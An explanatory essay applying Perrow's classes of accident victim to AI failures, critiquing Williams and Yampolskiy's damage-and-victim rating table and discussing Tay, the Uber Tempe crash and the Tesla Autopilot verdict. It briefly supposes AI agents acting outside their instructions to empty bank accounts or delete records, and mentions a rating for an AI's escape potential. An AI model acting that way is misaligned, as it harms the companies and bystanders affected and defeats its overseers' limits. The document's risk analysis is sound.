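# Who is harmed when AI systems fail: classes of accident victim and how much each should count

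## The four classes of accident victim and the idea of moral weight

Charles Perrow, a sociologist at Yale, sorted accident victims into four classes in *Normal Accidents*, his 1984 book on nuclear plants, chemical works, ships and other hazardous systems. The first class is people who were running the system, the second is people who worked beside it or had paid to use it, the third is people who had nothing to do with it, and the fourth is people not yet born. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (Williams and Yampolskiy, 2021) draws on the book's theory of accidents for a framework about AI. The classes raise the moral question of whether a death should count for more or less depending on which class the victim belongs to.

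One explosion can harm several classes of victim at once. In 1974 a chemical plant at Flixborough, England, blew up while making an ingredient for nylon. The explosion killed 28 people and injured more than a hundred, according to Dick Piccard's (2011) review of *Normal Accidents* for an Ohio University course. It wrecked the plant and part of the nearby town, endangering operators, other workers and residents, who all had quite different relations to the plant. Perrow's encyclopedia entry *Accidents, Normal* notes that few workers were on the site that Saturday and most of the townspeople were away shopping. There could have been many more victims on a weekday.

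### Accidents, expected deaths and moral weight

Perrow defined an accident as an unintended and unfortunate event that damages people or objects and disrupts the system. He also set a minimum scale for it. In Piccard's account, trouble confined to one valve or one steam generator is only an "incident". It becomes an accident when it spreads to a subsystem, such as a reactor's whole secondary cooling circuit, or to the entire plant.

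The lack of intention is the part of this definition that carries over most easily to AI. An AI accident is harm that the people who build or run the system did not intend, including harm an AI agent causes by acting outside its instructions. A fraudster who robs someone with the help of a chatbot has not caused an accident. Usage varies. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, treat accidents as something that makes other risks worse, and they put AI systems that pursue goals nobody wanted under a separate heading, misalignment. Under the broader definition above, unintended harm from misaligned systems is also an accident.

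Risk combines how likely a harm is with how large it would be. The simplest way to combine them is to multiply each possible accident's probability by the number of people it would kill, then add up the results to get the expected deaths. A plant with a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of an accident that would kill 2,000 people has two expected deaths a year. So does a mine that reliably kills two miners a year. A 1985 review of *Normal Accidents* in the *Columbia Journal of Environmental Law* quotes Philip Handler, a former president of the US National Research Council, who asked whether a very small chance of a very large catastrophe is more or less acceptable than a near guarantee of a few casualties annually. Comparing expected deaths doesn't settle his question when the totals are equal, as they are for the plant and the mine.

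Moral weight is how much a given harm to a person counts in a decision, apart from how likely or how large the harm is. With E₁ to E₄ for the expected deaths in each of Perrow's four classes and w₁ to w₄ for the weights, the quantity to compare between two options is

w₁E₁ + w₂E₂ + w₃E₃ + w₄E₄.

Conventional risk assessment gives every victim a weight of one. Perrow objected, as Piccard reports it, that this treats 50 deaths in scattered traffic accidents over a holiday weekend the same as 50 deaths in a town of 100 downwind of a nuclear plant. It's a good objection, but it concerns the amount of harm rather than moral weight. The second case does more harm because the survivors lose their community as well as their neighbours.

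*Dead Children* (2011), a law article, argues that a tort system meant to deter careless conduct should, as a starting point, impose duties of care twice as stringent where the potential victims are children, and award twice the damages when a child dies. Suppose one design is expected to kill three adults and another is expected to kill two children. The second is safer if all deaths count equally, but worse if children's deaths count double (four against three). The evidence for doubling comes from bioethics research, surveys of what people would pay, and studies of consumer behaviour. It is evidence of how much people do care, so someone could accept all of it and still deny that a child's death ought to count double.

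### Perrow's four classes

The Columbia review quotes the passage in which Perrow introduced his classes:

- First-party victims are the operators of the system.
- Second-party victims are non-operating personnel and users, such as the passengers on a ship. Piccard adds the truck driver who delivers materials to a chemical plant.
- Third-party victims are bystanders, such as people on the ground where an airliner comes down.
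- Fourth-party victims are fetuses and future generations, whom an accident reaches mainly through radiation or toxic chemicals.

From the first class to the third, people are less and less involved in the system. The fourth class differs from the third mostly in being further away in time.

Perrow wrote that, generally, as one moves from operators to future generations, the number of people rises geometrically, the risky activity is less well compensated, and the risks are increasingly unknown.

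The claim about numbers fits some systems much better than others. A modern chemical plant has a few skilled operators in a control room and perhaps a city outside the fence, so Piccard concludes that accidents there will usually have few first- or second-party victims and that the catastrophic risk falls on everyone else. In an ordinary airliner crash, however, most of the dead are passengers. Even for nuclear power, the claim describes the people an accident could harm, not those harmed so far. As far as Piccard knew in 2011, every accident at a US nuclear plant had hurt only first-party victims, and very few of those.

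Perrow's encyclopedia entry explains why the gap between the two can be so wide. A release of poison gas becomes a catastrophe only if the volume is large, the wind blows the right way, people live nearby in houses that let the gas in, nobody warns them, and the plant's emergency efforts fall short. If any one of these conditions is missing, the same release may kill hardly anyone. The entry cites a US government estimate of 17 releases in 20 years that had the potential for mass death but lacked the other conditions. Warning alone can save many lives. About 3,000 people died when the Vaiont dam in Italy failed and nobody had warned them, while a few hours' notice of a dam failure in the United States kept the deaths to a handful.

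As compensation for the risk, an operator gets a wage, which may include extra pay for the danger, and a passenger gets a journey. A resident downwind may get nothing. Piccard says the same of future generations. This seems a little too strong, since they may inherit some of the wealth that a technology creates, though they certainly have no chance to negotiate their compensation.

### What Perrow did with the classes

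Perrow used the classes to work out how bad each technology's accidents could be, so that he could decide which technologies a society should keep. He wrote, in a passage that the Columbia review quotes, "I have ignored first-party victims entirely". For second-party victims, mostly passengers, he counted more than 100 deaths as a catastrophe, and added that a threshold of 200 would not have changed the analysis. For third- and fourth-party victims, he ranked nuclear power, nuclear weapons and accidents with recombinant DNA highest, with potential deaths in the thousands or millions. Chemical plants and marine accidents ranked lower, with potential deaths normally in the hundreds.

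(A "catastrophe" on this scale is tiny by the standards of current writing on AI. Grey and Segerie use the word catastrophic for risks that affect roughly a tenth of the world's population.)

He then weighed each system's catastrophic potential against what people would lose by doing without it. In Piccard's summary, the systems to abandon included nuclear power and nuclear weapons, those to restrict included some marine transport and DNA research, and those to tolerate and improve included chemical plants, air traffic control, mining and highway safety.

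Perrow's book was about victims other than operators. He wrote that most safety work deals with operators, the first-party victims, "rightly enough", and he did not say that they matter less. But leaving them out has the same arithmetical effect as giving them a moral weight of zero. Mining, which mostly kills miners, is among the systems to tolerate, and a reader would have to count the miners to judge whether it belongs there.

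His case against nuclear power had two premises. One was that serious accidents are bound to happen sooner or later. The other, which the Columbia review stresses, was about who the victims would be, since an accident could be catastrophic for bystanders and future generations. *IEEE Technology and Society Magazine* (2018) attributes to him the blunter view that hazardous systems with unborn victims, such as nuclear power, should be ruled out.

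The estimates under this ranking were rough, and one of them failed almost at once. About half a year after the book came out, a Union Carbide pesticide plant at Bhopal, in India, leaked toxic gas over the neighbouring settlements. According to the Columbia review, the gas pressure exceeded the design limit of the scrubber that should have neutralised it, the water curtain reached about 100 feet while the gas floated some 30 feet higher, and in the confusion everybody forgot the evacuation buses. Piccard gives 2,000 immediate deaths and perhaps 8,000 later ones; Perrow's entry gives a range of 4,000 to 10,000. Perrow had written that chemical plants would "normally" kill bystanders in the hundreds. That wording allows for an exception like Bhopal, but it does little to support the ranking, which depended on guesses about these numbers.

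### Objections

The Columbia reviewer admired the book but thought its moral reasoning thin. Perrow was indignant at companies that put a dollar value on life, citing Ford's decision not to protect the Pinto's fuel tank, yet his own test of "catastrophic potential" seemed to the reviewer to be a body count under a politer name. The reviewer had a point, since Perrow himself called his weighing of the systems impressionistic, and his threshold of 100 deaths, which could as well be 200, does not rest on a worked-out theory of what makes a death matter. But counting deaths is not a fault in itself, since a measure of expected deaths does the same. The more serious gap is in how Perrow decides whose deaths to count, a choice that needs a moral defence which a death total cannot supply.

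The reviewer's other complaint was about pollution. Perrow openly excluded what he called "run of the mill pollution" because it is a product of normal operation, and he gave only a few pages to damage that builds up in small steps. The 1999 edition of *Normal Accidents* says that petrochemical plants have contributed very little to human suffering as disasters go, and adds in the same sentence that this leaves out air pollution and other contamination. The exclusion fits his definition, since a factory that emits smoke as designed has not had an accident, but the reviewer found it strange in a writer so concerned with future generations. Slow contamination is one of the likelier ways to harm them, and a risk assessment that covers only accidents will miss it, however much weight it gives fourth-party victims.

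Perrow's theory of why accidents happen is also disputed. He held that accidents are inevitable, or "normal", in systems that are both complex, meaning their parts can interact in ways no operator foresees, and tightly coupled, meaning a failure in one part spreads to others before anyone can stop it. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, accept that both features raise the risk but call his conclusion too pessimistic. They read Perrow as considering only one engineering remedy, redundancy, which means backup parts and extra safety devices. He was right that these add complexity and sometimes cause the accidents they are meant to prevent, but engineers can also replace a hazardous material with a harmless one, loosen the coupling or simplify the design. They can also provide lifeboats without predicting every way a ship might sink.

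The four classes apply whichever side is right, because a victim's class depends on their relation to the system and not on the cause of the failure. Perrow, for example, did not regard Bhopal as a true system accident, since he blamed it on large and avoidable mistakes by designers, managers and workers, but the residents who died were still third-party victims. His verdict on nuclear power does depend on the theory, because the argument for abandoning the technology loses one of its two premises if good engineering can prevent the accidents.

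### Less likely, less known, less important

People who say that an assessment should give less attention to harm that is distant in involvement, place or time may mean that such harm is less likely, that we know less about it, or that it matters less.

Suppose a leaking waste store has a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing a worker this year and a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing someone fifty years from now. The expected deaths, 0.001 and 0.0001, already reflect that the later death is ten times less likely. An assessor who reduces the second figure again because the death is "remote" has counted the lower probability twice, unless there is some further reason for the reduction.

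Ignorance, by contrast, does not always make a risk smaller. Suppose the assessors doubt their 1 in 10,000 and think the true chance is equally likely to be 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100,000. The average is about 1 in 2,000, which raises the expected deaths fivefold. Other patterns of doubt would lower the figure or leave it unchanged. Confident estimates can also be far too low. In the physicist Richard Feynman's account of the early Space Shuttle, which Piccard retells, managers put the chance of catastrophe on a mission at about 1 in 100,000 or less, while the engineers closest to the machine put it between 1 in 100 and 1 in 200. Perrow's third generalisation, that risks become less known from operators to future generations, is a claim about ignorance. It gives a reason to distrust the estimates for bystanders and future people, but not to care less about them.

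Only the last of the three is about moral weight. Someone who thinks the death in fifty years matters half as much will multiply it by 0.5, and no discovery about the waste store could prove them right or wrong.

In practice, the three are hard to separate. Perrow discussed polling in which experts and members of the public rated thirty activities on characteristics such as how voluntary, well known and dreaded their risks were, and then on how risky they were overall. The two groups largely agreed about the characteristics but disagreed about the overall riskiness. In Piccard's summary, the experts seemed to follow the actuarial figures, while the public responded much more to uncertainty, catastrophe and effects on future generations. The public may have given future people extra weight, or it may have distrusted the experts' numbers. A single score for "riskiness" cannot distinguish the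 two.

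## How the classes were applied to AI systems

Perrow's classes came to AI through a 2009 article about organisations in the journal *Human Relations*. In it, Samir Shrivastava, Karan Sonpar and Federica Pazzaglia tried to reconcile Perrow's theory with its main rival, high reliability theory, which is about organisations that run dangerous systems for long periods without a major accident. Williams and Yampolskiy cite this article rather than Perrow for their definitions of the four classes. They also adapted a grid from it for predicting how much damage an accident could do and how distant its victims could be.

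As they summarise it, the reconciliation depends on time. An organisation can be very safe while its staff follow procedures closely, but a good record makes them complacent, and daily practice drifts away from the written rules. If an emergency then requires everyone to coordinate tightly again, they no longer know how, and the result is the kind of accident Perrow predicted. The sociologist Barry Turner had described a similar "incubation period" before disasters. According to *Barry Turner*, an article about his work, events that conflict with accepted beliefs about a hazard build up unnoticed during this period until an incident exposes them. Perrow rejected the reconciliation because he held that a system's complexity and coupling don't depend on how long it has been running.

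Williams and Yampolskiy kept the grid but dropped most of the analysis of organisations. Their ratings describe a system at one moment, and mostly its technology. This omission matters if Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009) are right that organisational factors play a role in almost all accidents. A company that has let its safety procedures lapse could get the same victim rating as a careful company with the same product.

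### From the AI to its victims

The assessor first identifies what the AI controls. Williams and Yampolskiy call these things targets, and one AI usually has several. In a chemical plant, the target could be the electrical signal from the controller, the valve that the signal opens, the flow of fluid through the valve, or the reaction downstream. They advise choosing targets at very different scales and rating each one separately, since an assessor who looks only at the valve may miss what happens in the reaction.

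The assessor also records whether a person could step in before a malfunction turns into an accident. This depends on the delay between the AI's output and its effect, how visible the system's workings are, how often somebody checks on it, and how easily an operator could correct a failure.

The assessor next estimates the maximum damage by imagining that a human adversary has taken control of the AI and wants to do as much harm as possible. Williams and Yampolskiy treat the result as a cap, and expect accidents to do much less harm. They counted 92 incidents in a public database of AI failures, of which only 8 involved any malicious intent. But the cap is hard to estimate. If an AI controls the cooling of a nuclear plant, one assessor may expect the backup system to work and put the damage at a lost day of production. Another may suppose that the backup fails too and the plant loses its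 core. A third may imagine the containment failing as well, with harm to millions of people nearby.

The assessor then rates coupling and complexity as low, medium or high. Together, these ratings give the risk of a "system accident", which arises from interactions between parts. The risk is catastrophic only if the coupling is tight and the interactions are complex. Williams and Yampolskiy admit that complexity depends partly on the observer, since a process that confuses a new operator may look simple to an experienced one.

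The last step considers the victims along with two further ratings, energy level and knowledge gap. Energy level is the amount of energy available to the system or produced by it. Household appliances and computers count as low; transport, small factories and mining as medium; and space travel, nuclear power and some chemical plants as high. The knowledge gap is the difference between how well people understand a technology and how widely they use it. It is large for a poorly understood technology that companies already use in their products, and almost zero for a mature technology run by trained people.

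| Energy level | Low knowledge gap | Medium knowledge gap | High knowledge gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | H3 | H3 | C4 |
| Medium | M3 | M3 | H4 |
| Low | L2 | L2 | M4 |

The letter stands for the amount of damage: low, medium, high or catastrophic. The number stands for the most distant class of victim, from 1 for operators to 4 for future generations.

The nine cells follow two rules. The damage follows the energy level, and goes up one step if the knowledge gap is high. The victim number is 4 if the knowledge gap is high; otherwise it is 2 for low-energy systems and 3 for the rest. A medium knowledge gap has the same effect as a low one.

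The rule for victims applies in reverse Perrow's generalisation that risks become less known from operators to future generations. But a poorly known risk does not necessarily fall on future generations. A badly tested drug may harm only the patients who take it. Good understanding of a risk also does not protect people who live later. A nuclear plant with mature technology and trained staff could have a low knowledge gap and be classed as H3, with no future victims, even though its radiation could harm later generations.

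The 4 makes more sense as a precaution, because nobody can rule out lasting effects from a technology that nobody understands. That uncertainty is a good reason to investigate further, but an assessor can learn very little from it about who the victims would be.

The table also has no cell with a 1. Williams and Yampolskiy print a figure with the same two axes, divided into four quadrants. Three of the quadrants match corners of the table (M4, H3 and C4). The fourth is for low energy and a low knowledge gap. According to the caption, it has the lowest damage and only first parties suffer, but the table has L2 there. Williams's master's thesis, which contains the same table, credits the figure directly to Shrivastava and colleagues, so the change from 1 to 2 may have been made during the adaptation.

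This matters more for factories than for gadgets. *Classification Schemas for Artificial Intelligence Failures* (Scott and Yampolskiy, 2019) mentions a 2,500-pound industrial robot that came up behind its operator without warning and killed him in the 1980s. A small factory has medium energy, so the table would put such a robot at M3 or H4. If a fence keeps everyone but the operator away from it, the true answer is 1.

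### The worked examples

Williams and Yampolskiy apply their framework to a Roomba robot vacuum, HAL-9000 and Tay. HAL-9000 is the computer that runs a spaceship and kills its crew in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Tay was a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016 and withdrew after users manipulated it into producing hate speech.

| System and target | Maximum damage | Energy | Knowledge gap | Rating |
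|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roomba: movement around the home | $200 | Low | Low | L2 |
| Roomba: cleanliness of the floor | $0 | Low | Low | L2 |
| HAL-9000: life support | $10 billion and 4 lives | Low | Low | L2 |
| HAL-9000: navigation | $10 billion and 4 lives | Medium | Low | M3 |
| HAL-9000: social interaction with the crew | $5 billion | Low | High | M4 |
| Tay: writing tweets | Loss of reputation | Low | Medium | L2 |

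The Roomba's rating of 2 is sensible, although the estimate of maximum damage was too low. A similar robot tangled itself in the hair of someone sleeping on the floor, and paramedics had to free them. Williams and Yampolskiy say in a footnote that this was more harm than they had thought possible. But the victim presumably lived with the machine, so the rating is still right.

The rating for HAL's life support is much worse. It is "low damage", on the same line as an estimated maximum of ten billion dollars and four lives. This can happen because the table uses only energy and the knowledge gap, not the maximum damage. A crew without air will die whether an enemy or a bug has cut it off, so the low rating can't be justified by saying that the maximum describes sabotage while the letter describes an accident, which usually does less damage. The energy rating is odd too. Williams and Yampolskiy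 list space travel among high-energy systems, but give none of HAL's targets a high energy rating. Under their own definition, life support would be H3.

The victim numbers for HAL are also hard to defend. Navigation gets a 3, the class for bystanders, though there are few bystanders near a ship in deep space. Social interaction gets a 4, the class for future generations, because nobody had tested how a small crew would live with a new kind of AI. The lack of testing is a reason to expect surprises, but it's hard to see how a conflict on board would harm future generations.

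Tay's rating has the opposite fault. A 2 means that only staff and users are harmed, but Tay's hate speech could also target people who never used Tay or Twitter, and they could suffer from what it encouraged others to say. Williams and Yampolskiy also describe the maximum damage only from the company's side, as lost reputation. In their discussion of Tay, they later call its damage potential high, which contradicts the L in the table and seems closer to the truth.

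The result for Tay also depends heavily on a debatable rating of the knowledge gap. It was rated medium because companies had released chatbots on a large scale only a few times before, but another assessor could rate it high for the same reason. Tay would then move from L2 to M4, and its most distant victims would change from users to future generations. No rating of the knowledge gap would make them bystanders.

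### Whether energy is a usable measure for software

Energy is a reasonable guide to how far harm can travel from a boiler or a dam. *Disaster equals energy plus misinformation*, Howd's (2018) column about Turner's work, has a title that closely matches the grid's two axes. But energy is an imperfect guide even in industry. People died at Bhopal because the gas was poisonous, and its energy had little to do with their deaths.

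The measure does not work for software, because computers count as low energy and the low-energy row of the table contains no 3. An AI that runs on a computer and affects only information can therefore never get a 3, the rating for harm that reaches bystanders but no one further. Yet Scott and Yampolskiy's list of AI failures includes several such systems whose victims were bystanders. A Chinese facial recognition system publicly shamed a woman as a jaywalker after it mistook her photograph on the side of a bus for her. Police falsely arrested a man after systems at Apple misidentified him as someone who had stolen from its stores.

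The amount of damage is also hard to classify. Scott and Yampolskiy report that trading programs helped push the Dow Jones index down by about 9% for 36 minutes in the "Flash Crash" of May 2010. Williams and Yampolskiy cite automated trading as especially hazardous because it can go from apparently normal to catastrophic before any operator notices. But it has the energy level of an office computer, so the table rates its potential damage as medium at most.

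A present-day AI agent that can read a company's email, run code and make payments has a low energy level. If thousands of companies use it and nobody can reliably predict what it will do, the knowledge gap is high, and the agent is classed as M4. An agent built on the same model but able only to draft replies for a person to approve is also classed as M4, although it could do very little without human help. The first agent could empty a bank account or delete another company's records by acting outside its instructions.

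Assessors can partly solve this problem by choosing the targets well. If the agent controls a chemical plant, the assessor should rate the energy of the plant, not of the computer, and the result could be C4. This is the right way to use the framework, and it solves the problem wherever software moves something physical. It doesn't help if the target is information, such as a bank balance, a medical record or a police file.

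Access, reach and reversibility would be better measures for such targets. Access means the accounts, data, money and machines the AI can act on. Reach means how many people its actions can affect before anyone stops it, and whether they include people who have never dealt with it. Reversibility means whether anyone can undo the harm.

Suppose one agent can edit a test database that the company backs up every night, while another can publish updates to a program that thousands of other companies install automatically. Both use about the same energy. The first agent has narrow access, its mistakes affect only a few colleagues, and the company can undo them by morning using the backup. The second agent's mistakes can affect the customers of companies that have never heard of the agent. If a mistake exposes those customers' medical records, nobody can undo the exposure once other people have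 read them. Reach would therefore help to separate users from bystanders, and harm that nobody can undo is most likely to last into later generations.

The framework already rates correctability, which is similar to reversibility, but this rating mostly measures whether an operator can switch the AI off or bring in a backup. Microsoft could easily switch Tay off, but doing so did not help the people who had already read its tweets.

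These measures also have drawbacks. An assessor can quickly find out how much power a machine uses, but access changes every time someone grants a new permission. An agent acting outside its instructions may also gain access that nobody gave it, so the assessor would have to guess what it could obtain as well as list what it has. Williams and Yampolskiy rate an AI's "escape potential", meaning its tendency and ability to break out of the limits set for it, on a scale from 0 to 3. They don't use this rating to predict who the victims will be, but it would be an obvious starting point.

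### The ethics committee

The framework has one practical use for the victim number, which is deciding when a system needs an ethics committee. Williams and Yampolskiy say that a committee is "absolutely necessary for continued operation" if significant damage to third and fourth parties is possible, because bystanders and future people cannot distance themselves from the risk and may not know about it. Harm to operators and other workers, by contrast, is "internal to the business". The rule does not settle the moral question of whether harm to people who are unaware of a risk should get extra weight. A committee that gave every death the same weight could still be useful, because it would make someone ask about people who cannot speak up for themselves.

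This explanation does not fit the definitions, however. Williams and Yampolskiy define second parties as other personnel and users, but when they justify the rule, they describe the first two classes as people who work in the same facility as the AI, which leaves out users. The owner of a Roomba is a second party, but an injury in her living room is not internal to the company that made the robot, and she may know very little about the risk.

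"Significant" isn't defined either. Transport systems have medium energy, so every AI that controls a fleet of lorries is at least M3. If medium damage is significant, each of these fleets needs an ethics committee. If it isn't, only high-energy systems and medium-energy systems with a high knowledge gap need one, and the rule doesn't apply to software agents at M4.

None of the measures suggested in the three worked examples result from the rule. HAL's social interaction gets an M4, but the measures suggested for HAL are an easier way to shut it down and regular checks for anomalies. Tay does get an ethics board, but under a separate requirement that applies whenever an AI reaches level 2 for autonomy, goal complexity, escape potential or resemblance to a human. Tay reached level 2 for autonomy.

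The journal version of Williams and Yampolskiy's paper describes the framework as a way to direct attention without "unwieldy amounts of accuracy". This is a fair defence of the rough ratings, because a company that considers who is downstream of each of several targets will probably notice things it would otherwise have missed, even if it gets some letters wrong. It is a weaker defence of the committee rule. A company with a mature facial recognition system would read L2 off the table and conclude that it had no bystanders to worry about.

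### Sorting by individual, corporation and community

Scott and Yampolskiy had already sorted the consequences of AI failures differently, by whether they affect individuals, corporations or communities, and by whether the harm is physical, mental, emotional, financial, social or cultural. They define a community as any group organised for purposes other than business, from a family to a nation. For example, they always assign physical harm to individuals, and they assign social harm to communities. They also record how intentional the failure was, how easily it could have been prevented, and at what stage of the product's life it arose.

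The scheme seems to handle Tay better than the later table does. In 2019, Scott and Yampolskiy coded Tay's racist output as social harm to a community, which covers people who never exchanged a message with it. The 2021 table, from a paper Yampolskiy also helped to write, confines the harm to users.

But the scheme does not record the victim's relation to the system, which is what Perrow's classes distinguish. The same code, physical harm to individuals, covers a pedestrian killed by an Uber car in semi-autonomous operation, a crash in which a Tesla had asked its driver to intervene, and a factory worker impaled by ten foot-long spikes. The pedestrian was a bystander, the driver was at least partly operating the car, and the factory worker was there to do a job. Someone who thinks a company owes more to the pedestrian than to its own staff, or the reverse, could not apply that view using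 Scott and Yampolskiy's codes. The codes also have no separate category for future generations.

A group's size is also separate from its relation to the system. Scott and Yampolskiy let "individuals" range from one person to the whole human race, because the label describes the level at which a failure acts, not the number of people it affects. A failure that injures a million users separately still counts as harm to individuals. To show both who the victims are and what they lose, an assessor would have to record their relation to the system as well as the kind of harm. For Tay, the assessor would record social harm to a community, many of whose members were third parties.

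## Operators, other staff, users and bystanders: definitions and borderline cases

To record a victim's relationship to an AI system, an assessor needs definitions that also cover people Perrow did not have in mind, such as a job applicant rejected by a program.

An operator is a person who is running or supervising the system when it fails. This excludes an engineer who designed the system a year earlier and an off-duty pilot sitting in the cabin. Other staff work at the site, or elsewhere on the same system, without running it. Users, such as passengers, use the system for their own purposes. Bystanders do not run the system, work with it or use it. People who live later are a separate class.

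*Normal Accidents* groups other staff with users as second-party victims, though Perrow wasn't consistent. A shorter list of his, quoted in Ohio University's *Book Review*, names operators, passengers, innocent bystanders and future generations, and omits workers such as cleaners and delivery drivers.

The merger mattered little for Perrow, who focused on outsiders. It causes more trouble with AI, where staff and users differ a lot in how well prepared they are. Winfield, Winkle and colleagues (2020), in *Robot Accident Investigation*, point out that operators of industrial robots must take training courses and follow strict safety protocols, and that factories keep the robots in safety cages. Care robots and robot toys, by contrast, are for frail old people and children, who get little more preparation than they would for a household appliance. An employer can also retrain forty technicians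 in a week, while a company with a hundred million users can do little more than show them a warning. Staff are also paid to be near the system, whereas users often pay to use it.

A member of staff can become an operator for part of a shift. Winfield and colleagues cite a Finnish study of 25 severe accidents with robots and similar machines between 1989 and 2006, three of them fatal. Only about a fifth happened while the machine was running undisturbed, and many happened during troubleshooting. A technician who climbs in to free a jammed part is in charge of the machine for those few minutes, whatever her job title.

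### Five tests

Five questions help to place a person:

- Control: can they stop the system, or change what it does, in the time available?
- Knowledge: do they know that the system is there and roughly what could go wrong?
- Consent: have they agreed to the risk, and could they have refused at a reasonable cost?
- Benefit: do they get what the system is for?
- Pay: does anyone pay them for working with it or near it?

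Benefit and pay need separate questions because Perrow's single idea of compensation covers both.

| Class | Control | Knowledge | Consent | Benefit | Pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | High | High | Yes, by taking the job | Mostly through the wage | Yes |
| Other staff | Low | Medium | Yes, by taking the job | Mostly through the wage | Yes |
| User | Low to medium | Low to medium | Usually | Yes | No |
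| Bystander | None | Low or none | No | Little or none | No |

These are only the usual scores. Slides from CAIDA, an internet research centre, apply Perrow's classes to internet users and distinguish active from passive risks. A risk is passive if safety is beyond the user's control, as on an airliner or at a concert, where somebody else usually profits. According to the slides, using the internet is a passive risk for most people, and many don't know they are taking it. Someone unaware of the risk is still plainly a user, but scores much like a bystander on control and knowledge.

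### Two car crashes

On 18 March 2018, one of Uber's test cars hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Software was driving the car, and an Uber safety driver sat behind the wheel to take over if it failed. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) describes the last few seconds. The software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never classified her as a pedestrian or correctly predicted her path. Uber had designed the system to rely on the safety driver rather than emergency braking once a collision was imminent. The safety driver was looking down towards her phone. She looked up about a second before the impact, began to steer 0.02 seconds before it, and was not hurt.

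The classes are easy to assign here. The safety driver was an operator because she could intervene, knew what she was supervising and had taken a paid job to do it. Herzberg was a bystander because, although she may have seen a car coming, she had no control over it and no reason to think software was driving.

Perrow's phrase "innocent bystanders" could cause confusion, because the NTSB lists Herzberg's own conduct among the factors that contributed to the crash. She was crossing at night, away from a crosswalk, and blood tests found drugs that can impair perception and judgement. Her conduct is relevant to who was at fault, but she was still a bystander because she was not using Uber's software.

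The NTSB named the safety driver's failure to watch the road as the probable cause, and listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and weak oversight of its drivers as contributing factors. The same report says that the NTSB does not assign blame, but readers may well take "probable cause" that way. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for situations in which a human operator takes the blame for a system's failure, much as the front of a car absorbs the force of a crash. The definition, as Winfield and colleagues quote it, covers accidents "not entirely in their control". Research on automation explains part of how this happens. Williams and Yampolskiy note that operators of highly automated systems pay less attention, understand the system less well, and lose practice at the task they may suddenly have to take over.

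The Tempe crash fits Elish's description in part. Uber had switched off the Volvo's own collision warning and automatic emergency braking without fully replacing them. Fortune (2019) reports that the company had gone down to one safety driver per car less than five months before the crash, while General Motors' Cruise used two, and that the unit testing the cars had no formal safety plan. But Fortune also reports that the driver was watching a video, and the NTSB found that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or soften it. She had real control in the moment and failed to use it, but like most operators, she had no control over the design of the car or of her job.

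*Benavides v. Tesla* concerns a driver who was not driving for work. In April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla in Key Largo, Florida, using Autopilot, a driver-assistance feature that he was supposed to supervise. He dropped his phone and bent to look for it while the car went through an intersection at about 62 mph, according to Insurance Journal (2026). The car hit Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, who, DW reports, were standing next to their parked car. Benavides Leon died, and Angulo was badly injured.

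McGee was a user because he had the car for his own purposes, and also an operator because he was supervising Autopilot when it failed. He was not paid or trained to supervise it, as an employed safety driver would be. Benavides and Angulo were bystanders.

In August 2025, the jury in Benavides assigned 67% of the responsibility to the driver, McGee, and 33% to Tesla, which was ordered to pay more than $42 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) explains that most people who have died in Autopilot crashes were the drivers themselves, and its *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* describes Benavides as the first such case with a third-party victim. A driver who sued Tesla and was found 67% responsible would collect nothing in most US states. This difference follows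 from the victims' share of the fault, not from an intent to reward bystanders, and a bystander who had stepped into the road without looking might also have recovered less.

Being bystanders weakened the plaintiffs' case on one point. WSHB, a law firm writing from the defence side, notes that the judge dismissed their claim for negligent misrepresentation because Tesla did not owe them the direct duty that the claim required. Unlike a customer, a bystander usually can't say that she relied on what the company told her about its product.

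The driver's knowledge of the risk was also in dispute. The warnings in the owner's manual seemed unambiguous to the judge (Bloomberg Law, *Tesla Autopilot Suit Over Fatal Florida Crash Goes to Trial*, 2025), but the plaintiffs' side argued that they were hard to access. Tesla has appealed, blaming McGee's recklessness and denying that any defect caused the crash (Curley, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*, 2026). The plaintiffs reply that the jury heard enough evidence to conclude that McGee had been misled about Autopilot's safety (Curley, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*, 2026). If he was misled, he may have known little more about Autopilot's limits than the people in the car's path, though he would still have been a user and an operator.

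### Patients, job applicants and data labellers

A doctor who consults an AI diagnostic tool is its operator, since she decides what to ask it and whether to follow its advice. Her patient is much like an airline passenger. He gets the benefit and has normally agreed to the treatment, so he counts as a user even if he never touches the software.

In robotic surgery, too, the person most at risk is clearly the patient, not the surgeon operating the robot. Winfield and colleagues cite a survey of 10,624 reports to the US Food and Drug Administration between 2000 and 2013, a period with more than 1.75 million robotic procedures. The reports included 1,391 patient injuries and 144 deaths, or about one reported death for every 12,000 procedures, though a report doesn't prove that the robot caused the death.

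The operator may still get the blame. Fernández Llorca, Charisi and colleagues (2022), in *Liability Regimes in the Age of AI*, write that when an AI system only supplies knowledge or recommendations, the person operating it is ultimately responsible for the decision. That seems fair to a doctor who can judge the advice for herself, but much less fair to one who can't. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, describe a hospital algorithm for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that made significantly more errors than its developer had advertised. A spokesperson for the developer said customers could tailor the model to their own practice.

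Patients are harder to classify when the software is meant to benefit somebody else. Suppose a hospital uses a program to pick patients for early discharge because it needs the beds. A patient who goes home too soon is a bystander to the program, even though he uses the hospital, because he did not choose the program, may never have heard of it, and gets nothing from it.

Job applicants are in a similar position. The employer uses the screening software and saves time by reading fewer applications. The applicant may not know that the software exists, and can refuse it only by giving up on the job. She scores like a bystander on all five tests, though unlike a pedestrian she has sent the system her own details. Calling her a user would be a mistake, because an assessor might then assume she had accepted the risk by ticking a box on the application form.

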